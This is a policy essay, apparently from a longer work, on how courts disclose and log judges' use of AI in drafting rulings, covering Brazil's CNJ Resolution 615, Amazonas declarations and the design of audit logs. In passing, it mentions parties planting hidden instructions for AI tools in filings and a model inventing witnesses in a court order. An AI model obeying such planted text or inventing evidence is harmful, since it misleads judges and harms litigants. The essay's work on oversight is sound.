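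Judges also object that disclosure exposes their deliberations, which is a good argument against publishing every prompt. A careful judge might ask a model to draft the opposite result as a test, and wouldn't want the losing side to quote that draft on appeal. If judges had to publish their prompts, careful ones would probably stop running such tests. The objection is weak against a single sentence in the ruling, such as "A language model drafted these reasons after I had decided the case," which reveals no vote and no doubts. Newsom's practice makes sense when the model's answer serves as evidence of what a word means, because judges also cite the dictionaries they rely on.

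If a judge uses AI and doesn't say so, none of these forms lets a party find out, and the style of a ruling is poor evidence of it. Lebovits, a New York judge, thinks the best evidence is in clerks' emails, draft histories and prompt logs, which parties don't normally see. A duty to disclose therefore works mainly on honest judges, which is another reason not to make the label more damaging than necessary.

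### The clerk's name on the judgment

Singling out AI may also seem unfair because, as Schwartz concedes, judges generally don't disclose how they work with their clerks. A ruling that mentions Copilot's summaries but not the clerk who wrote all the reasons gives readers a distorted picture of who did the work.

Courts in England and Wales may also require more disclosure from witnesses than from judges. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council recommended that witnesses and experts declare any AI use in preparing their statements and reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). There is some reason for the difference, since a witness statement is valuable because it is the witness's own recollection, whereas an appeals court can test a judge's reasons whoever wrote them. But most readers think a judge's opinion is in the judge's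 own words too.

Dutch courts already disclose the human drafter by naming the clerk on the judgment. The name doesn't show how much the clerk wrote, but it let Mascini and Holvast study clerks directly, while American researchers had to infer clerks' contributions from word counts. Because the name is included routinely, readers have no reason to take it as an admission of anything.

The American reasons for keeping clerks anonymous don't apply to software. A clerk in a first job shouldn't take public blame for a judge's decision, but a model has no career to protect. Naming a model is also more useful than naming a clerk, because a clerk's mistakes are confined to one judge's cases and a model's may not be. If a drafting tool turns out to omit a common defence, a court that has named it in every ruling the tool drafted can find the affected parties and tell them.

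One rule could cover both law clerks and language models by requiring each ruling to state who or what wrote the first full draft of its reasons. A short note on the signature page, such as "first draft by a law clerk," would be enough. American judges would probably object more to disclosing a clerk's draft than a language model's.

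## Recording AI use inside the institution

Readers can learn who drafted a ruling from a note on the signature page only if the judge writes the note truthfully. A court can also have its software record AI use during drafting in an internal log, which the parties don't see by default. Brazil relies mainly on such logs.

### Brazil's registration rule

Resolution 615 (*Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025*, 2025) contains the AI rules of Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ). Under Article 19, paragraph 6, judges who use generative AI to help write a judicial act may choose whether to mention it in the decision, but the court's internal system must automatically register the use for statistics, monitoring and a possible audit.

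Article 33 repeats that mentioning AI in a decision is the signer's choice. It also requires courts to tell outside users, in plain language, about AI in the services they receive. A court must therefore tell someone who asks its chatbot about a form that the chatbot is AI, but it need not tell the losing party in a case that AI helped write the ruling.

Paragraph 6 is also limited to help with writing. If a judge reads a model's summary of the case, misses a defence that the summary left out, and then writes the ruling personally, the paragraph does not apply. Article 21 fills part of the gap by requiring electronic case systems that use AI to label its output in their usage logs, but a summary made outside those systems gets no label. Barboza and Buss (2026), in *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?* ("Who decides what the judge sees?"), argue that decisive steps of judging remain outside the resolution's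 control.

The paragraph also does not specify what an entry must contain. An entry such as "AI used, 2:05 p.m." would be enough to count uses of AI but would give an auditor almost nothing to examine.

### Ferrari's defence

Isabela Ferrari, the judge who helped draft the resolution, defends the rule by noting that Brazilian procedure doesn't require judges to describe everything that went into a decision. A judge can discuss a case with a colleague or rely on a particular textbook without mentioning either. If judges had to mention AI but not these, Ferrari argues, readers would see a "false dichotomy" between AI-assisted decisions and human ones. Registration still lets the court check quality and researchers study how AI affects judges' work, without exposing judges to public pressure over their methods.

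One judge who routinely uses AI doesn't mention it in her rulings. Neither her court nor the wider judiciary has a consistent practice, and she worries that if she alone disclosed her use, litigants would get a distorted picture of how her rulings compare with other judges'. She would rather the whole judiciary decided together on disclosure.

This is a reasonable position for one judge, but if every judge waits for a common practice, none will develop. The council could have created one but left the matter to each judge. Motta (2026), in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* ("Judges' use of AI soars, but lack of transparency is a gap"), reports council data showing that only 5.5 percent of judges systematically say when they use AI. So for most AI-assisted rulings, the internal log is probably the only record an outsider could check.

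Ferrari's comparison of using AI to consulting colleagues and textbooks supports withholding some information from the public, but not keeping a sparse internal log. If disclosure is optional, oversight depends almost entirely on what the court records, so the log has to be more detailed than in a country where judges tell the parties they used AI.

The judiciary also supervises itself under this rule. *A transparência no uso de IA generativa pelo Judiciário* (Brochado and Soares, 2026) discusses this problem as the limits of judicial self-regulation. The council wrote the rule, the courts it oversees keep the logs, and a committee of mostly judges and court officials evaluates the results. In the 2025 text, the bar, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society have seats on that committee but no votes. CNJ's *Resolução nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026) amended the article on the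 committee but did not change the registration rule.

Outsiders get some access to documents about the systems. Article 12 gives the bar, prosecutors and public defenders the reports on audits and monitoring. If there are signs that a system has violated fundamental rights, Article 5 lets them see its impact assessment and ask the committee to consider an audit. But neither article gives the losing party the log entry for their own ruling.

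### Tools that the log can't see

When a judge asks ChatJT, the labour courts' own tool, for a draft, the request passes through the judiciary's software, which can log it automatically. If the judge asks ChatGPT on a phone and copies the answer into the ruling, the court's software detects only that text has been added, as it would if the text came from an old ruling or a template. The duty to register also applies to ChatGPT, but the court's system cannot carry it out.

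The resolution relies on self-reporting to record AI use. Under Article 19, a judge who buys a commercial tool must inform the court about its use, and a manager must do so for staff. The courts then combine the reports and send them to the national committee. The article leaves the details to later regulation and doesn't require a separate report for each ruling. A court could therefore know that a judge subscribes to Claude without knowing which decisions Claude helped write.

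Private use of AI was common before the council regulated it. Ferrari and colleagues describe judges using ChatGPT and Claude to summarise documents, transcribe hearings and draft preliminary analyses. According to Ferrari, the council didn't ban private subscriptions partly because unauthorised use is hard to detect when the user is skilled; unreported use is just as hard to detect.

Judges also have the least reason to report the uses that matter most. *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* (Queiroz, 2026) describes a manual that Rio de Janeiro's judicial school published in November 2026. The manual lists the uses that the rules class as high-risk and prohibit with private tools, including weighing evidence in contested cases and forming legal conclusions about how a rule or precedent applies to specific facts. Most of the reasoning in a ruling consists of one or the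 other. A judge would lose nothing by reporting that ChatGPT corrected commas, but reporting that it wrote the reasons would come close to reporting a breach. The reports will therefore probably make private use look more harmless than it is.

The council's resolutions bind judges, who can face disciplinary proceedings for ignoring them (Ramos, 2026, *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial*). In February 2025 the council voted to censure a judge who had let a prosecutor make misogynistic remarks during a jury trial, partly because a council resolution had made a protocol on gender mandatory. The penalty is on hold because the judge has retired on health grounds. Such cases may lead judges to follow the AI rules more carefully, or to hide any use of a private chatbot.

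The resolution also makes some records easy to lose. Article 20 requires the AI systems that courts buy to protect privacy by design, which includes the option not to store users' questions and prompts, or to delete them. This protects litigants whose medical or family details appear in a prompt. But if a judge uses the option, an auditor will find an entry showing that AI helped with a ruling but no record of what the judge asked. The Rio manual warns that deleting a conversation doesn't guarantee that the data is gone, so the company could still have a prompt that the court no longer has.

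### Declarations in Amazonas

Júnior (2026) reports in *Uso de IA na justiça do Amazonas precisará ser declarado* that the 26 senior judges of the Amazonas state court approved a rule on July 28, 2026 requiring judges, staff and contractors to declare their use of AI. The rule covers decisions and any process that influences what a decision contains. Declarations are made in Projudi, the court's case system, and those who fail to make them may face a notice, a warning or disciplinary proceedings.

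This covers more than the national rule because it includes influence on content as well as help with writing, and because a person can declare a chatbot that the software can't detect. It still depends on honesty, although the penalties make not declaring riskier. The court exempts "merely instrumental" uses such as correcting text, formatting, translation, organisational summaries and routine procedural orders. The exemption for summaries is the doubtful one, because a summary that omits a witness or a defence can change a ruling more than rewording can. The scope of that exemption depends on how the court interprets "organisational".

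The Philippine framework leaves the record with the user, who may have to confirm that they kept the AI's output. This can preserve text from any tool, including a private one. But the person under inquiry then holds the evidence, and a judge worried about what it shows can delete it or keep a more favorable version instead.

A court doesn't have to trust any of these records completely, because it can compare them with the rulings themselves. Brazil is well placed to do this. According to Ferrari and colleagues, the council's central database, Codex, covers more than 337 million proceedings and includes the full text of documents. A researcher could use a detector to estimate the share of AI-drafted rulings in each court, correct for its false positives, and compare the estimate with the log. If the detector suggests that 30 percent of a court's rulings are AI-drafted and the log contains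 entries for 18 percent, then about 12 rulings in every 100 are missing from the log, or 40 percent of the AI-drafted ones:

Share missing = (estimated share − logged share) ÷ estimated share = (30 − 18) ÷ 30 = 40 percent

If the true share were 25 percent, the logs would be missing 28 percent of AI use, and at 35 percent they would be missing 49 percent. The comparison can't identify which judge failed to report, and it will count AI sentences that a judge copied from a lawyer's brief. But it could show the council which courts' logs are the least believable without requiring anyone to accuse a judge on the basis of writing style.

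### What Brazil has published so far

CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) maps the courts' AI projects using data collected between November 6 and 18, 2025. CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) counted 157 projects in 43 courts. That count is an upper limit on how many of these projects might need a working log. It doesn't show how many rulings the tools helped write or what an auditor found in the logs.

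Article 18 of the resolution requires the national committee to publish an annual report with audit results and an overview of AI use in the courts. The council didn't name the committee's members until August 2025, in CNJ's *Portaria Presidência nº 270 de 27 de agosto de 2025* (2025), an administrative order. It issued the committee's internal rules the following April in CNJ's *Portaria Presidência nº 166 de 23 de abril de 2026* (2026), more than 13 months after the resolution. Queiroz notes that the Rio manual, published seven months after that, gives no figures on AI-assisted decisions and doesn't name the commercial platforms that judges use.

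Another clause may discourage frank reporting. Article 1 requires public reports that make people aware of AI use "where applicable", without harming the efficiency or credibility of judicial decisions. An audit that found serious errors in 5 percent of AI-drafted rulings would and should harm their credibility. A court could cite this clause to avoid publishing the result, although the better reading is surely that credibility should depend on what audits find.

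### What a useful log would hold

*Despacho em SC usa IA com comandos antes de decisão judicial* (Pedrosa, 2026) reports that a court in Santa Catarina, in southern Brazil, published an order in September 2026 with the instructions to an AI tool still in it. With a log of the prompt and the draft, a reviewer could see within minutes what such a tool had written. The appeals judges who reviewed Carlos Richeri's judgment in a robbery case in Argentina had to guess what AI had written. A log recording only that he had used AI would not have helped them, because they already knew that.

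As far as their published rules show, none of the courts discussed here records all of the following fields. The table lists what each field could reveal and how it could mislead someone who read only that field.

| Field | What it can reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Which rulings a faulty model helped write | The same version can answer the same question differently |
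| Prompts | Whether the judge gave the model a result or asked for one | A judge may request the opposite result only as a test |
| Files supplied | Which briefs or evidence the model never received | The model may have skipped most of a file it did receive |
| First draft | Which errors came from the model | The "first" draft may be a rewrite of the judge's own text |
| Edits | What people changed, and who changed it | A careful reader may find little to change in a good draft |
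| Time from draft to signature | Whether anyone could have read the text | A draft can sit unread for a week |
| Result fixed first | Whether the judge changed the result after seeing the draft | The judge may already have consulted another tool |

Recording the version of an AI tool matters most when a fault is discovered later. Suppose a court issues 1,000 AI-drafted rulings a month and learns that one version, used for three months, regularly omitted a common defence. The court has to recheck 3,000 rulings if its log gives the version used for each one, but all 12,000 from that year if it knows only that the tool was in use. Article 21 requires Brazilian case systems to display the models they use and their versions, but courts need to update that display only every 12 months or after a significant change. Companies change their models more than once a year, and a court may not recognise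 that a change was significant until errors appear.

The list of files given to the model is the part of the log that most helps a losing party. If a ruling ignores the reply brief and the log shows that nobody gave the model that brief, that is the obvious explanation for the omission. It isn't proof, because the judge may have read the brief separately and thought it too weak to mention. The list would also help a court trace hidden instructions to the filing in which a party planted them. The Rio manual tells judges to identify and ignore such instructions.

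Logging the first draft and every edit takes little storage. A 5,000-word ruling is about 30 kilobytes, so a court that issued 500,000 rulings a year and kept five versions of each would need about 75 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. The log can link to the parties' filings in the case system instead of copying them. The main drawbacks are that logs take time to read and that people are uncomfortable knowing someone might read them.

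The log should also record who did what. In *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle* (Galf, 2026), the São Paulo judge Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho says he moved to a busy civil court in 2025 only because he was willing to use AI there. He planned the workflow openly with his staff, and he says that they check everything and that the process is far from "blind delegation". In chambers like his, several people may handle a draft before the judge signs it. A log that names who made each edit would help a careful judge show that the checking took place, which judges usually cannot do when a losing party alleges otherwise.

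### Reading the times and the edits

The time between draft and signature can show that a judge didn't read the whole draft, but it can't show that the judge did. At 250 words a minute, a 3,000-word ruling takes 12 minutes to read, so a judge who signed it two minutes after the model finished didn't read it through before signing. If the judge signed it the next morning, the log shows only that there was time to read it.

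Even in the two-minute case, the judge may have done nothing wrong. Brazilian judges issue many near-identical rulings, and a judge may know 2,800 of the 3,000 words from a template. Reading the 200 new words in each of 40 such rulings would take 32 minutes, after which the judge might sign all 40 within a minute. An auditor who looked only at the time between signatures would wrongly flag 39 of them. Auditors should therefore compare the total time spent on a batch of rulings with the amount of new text in it.

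The number of edits says little about a single ruling and much more about a few hundred. Suppose an audit finds serious errors in 4 percent of a tool's drafts, and a judge has signed 200 drafts without correcting anything of substance. The chance that none of the 200 contained a serious error is:

0.96^200 = 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,500

The judge almost certainly signed some drafts that contained errors, though no single ruling proves it. If the error rate were 1 percent, the chance that none of the drafts contained an error would be 13 percent, and the record would be weak evidence. The calculation also assumes that this judge's drafts are typical. A judge who uses the tool only for the simplest cases will see fewer errors and may have had nothing to correct.

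Once judges know that auditors look at these numbers, some will manipulate them without changing how they work. For example, a judge can let a draft sit overnight and swap a few adjectives before signing. Occasionally auditing the rulings themselves against the case file would catch what the log misses, and the log would help auditors choose which rulings to check.

The hardest thing to record honestly is whether the judge decided the case before the AI wrote the draft. The drafting tool could require the judge to enter the result and main grounds first, and store that entry with the time. Colombia's Constitutional Court had no such record when it accepted that a judge had decided before he asked ChatGPT. A stored entry would have been better evidence than the structure of his judgment, though a judge could still get a result from a private chatbot and enter it as their own.

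The system must also let judges change the result after reading the draft. A judge who finds that the draft for the chosen result doesn't hold together ought to reconsider, and shouldn't have to explain the change to a supervisor. Someone would have to read the drafts to tell whether the reasons exposed a bad decision or the model's draft led the judge to abandon a sound one, because both changes look the same in the log.

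### Who may open it

Different readers of a log need different fields. Statisticians can work with counts and tool names. Auditors need the drafts and the files, though not necessarily the judge's name. A disciplinary body needs the name, and an appeals court needs the parts that bear on the alleged error.

Judges will object that letting anyone read the log threatens the secrecy of deliberations, but this is a reason to seal only some of its fields. The argument is strong for prompts, where a judge may be thinking aloud, and for a draft of the opposite result. It is much weaker for the tool's version, the list of files and the time of signature, which reveal nothing about the judge's doubts.

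Logs could also threaten judges' independence. Ramos argues that the council's resolutions already steer judges towards what he calls "guided free conviction", since judges are influenced by the institution's expectations as well as the threat of penalties. If the log recorded how often each judge rejected the model's draft, a court president could use those figures to rank judges. China's courts reportedly count departures from the national model's recommendations in judges' performance reviews. The simplest protection is to bar anyone who decides on promotions from seeing the figures. Disciplinary bodies could open a log after a complaint about a particular ruling, but not search all the logs for someone to punish.

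These limits also make the log more accurate. The more judges fear that an entry will be used against them, the more they will turn to private chatbots that leave no entry. A court that used its log mainly to find faulty tools and warn affected parties would probably get fuller records than one that used it mainly to punish. But if the log could never be used against a judge, it would not help a party whose judge signed a ruling without reading it.

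A middle course is to let a party request the log by showing cause, meaning a concrete sign that something went wrong. A citation to a nonexistent case, evidence from someone who isn't in the record, or a leftover chatbot sentence would qualify. A ruling that never mentions the losing side's main argument might also qualify. Disliking the result or finding the style suspicious would not. A judge from outside the chambers would review the log first and release only the fields relevant to the error.

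In a case like the Mississippi order, with its four unknown witnesses, that judge would compare the first draft with the files. If the names appeared in the draft but in none of the files, the model had invented them. If they weren't in the draft, a person had added them later.

The log could also give parties evidence they now lack. Chubut's highest court applied a test of concrete harm. Under such a test, a party who could point only to a stray sentence in the ruling would have a far weaker claim than one who could show that the model never received the defence's evidence, that the ruling doesn't mention it, and that the judge signed within two minutes.

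The outside judge's work would be manageable if courts kept the threshold. As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 AI-drafted rulings led to 20 requests a year and each took the judge two hours, the total would be 40 hours. The workload would rise quickly if lawyers began to file a request with every appeal.

The cause requirement is weak because a party must notice a problem before asking for the log. It works for invented cases and missing arguments when the party has a competent lawyer, but it doesn't help a prisoner without one, or a party who lost because a slanted summary misled the judge without leaving a visible error. Parties also need to know that a log exists, and most won't if the ruling doesn't mention AI. A short statement in the ruling that a model drafted the reasons would solve that, so the log and public disclosure work better together than either does alone. Random audits would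 still be needed for errors that no party can see.

| | Public disclosure in the ruling | Internal-only log | Log that parties can open for cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns what | Parties and the public learn what the judge chooses to tell them | Court staff and auditors learn what the software recorded | A party with a specific complaint learns the fields that bear on it |
| Which errors surface | Those a party can find by checking the ruling against the file | Patterns across many rulings, if someone runs an audit | Errors visible in the ruling, along with how they got there |
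| Cost to judges | Some loss of trust, even for harmless uses | Little time, but a fear of being watched | Time spent on requests, and more guarded prompts |
| How a judge evades it | By saying nothing or using a stock sentence | By pasting from a private chatbot, or letting drafts sit before signing | By pasting from a private chatbot and removing visible traces |
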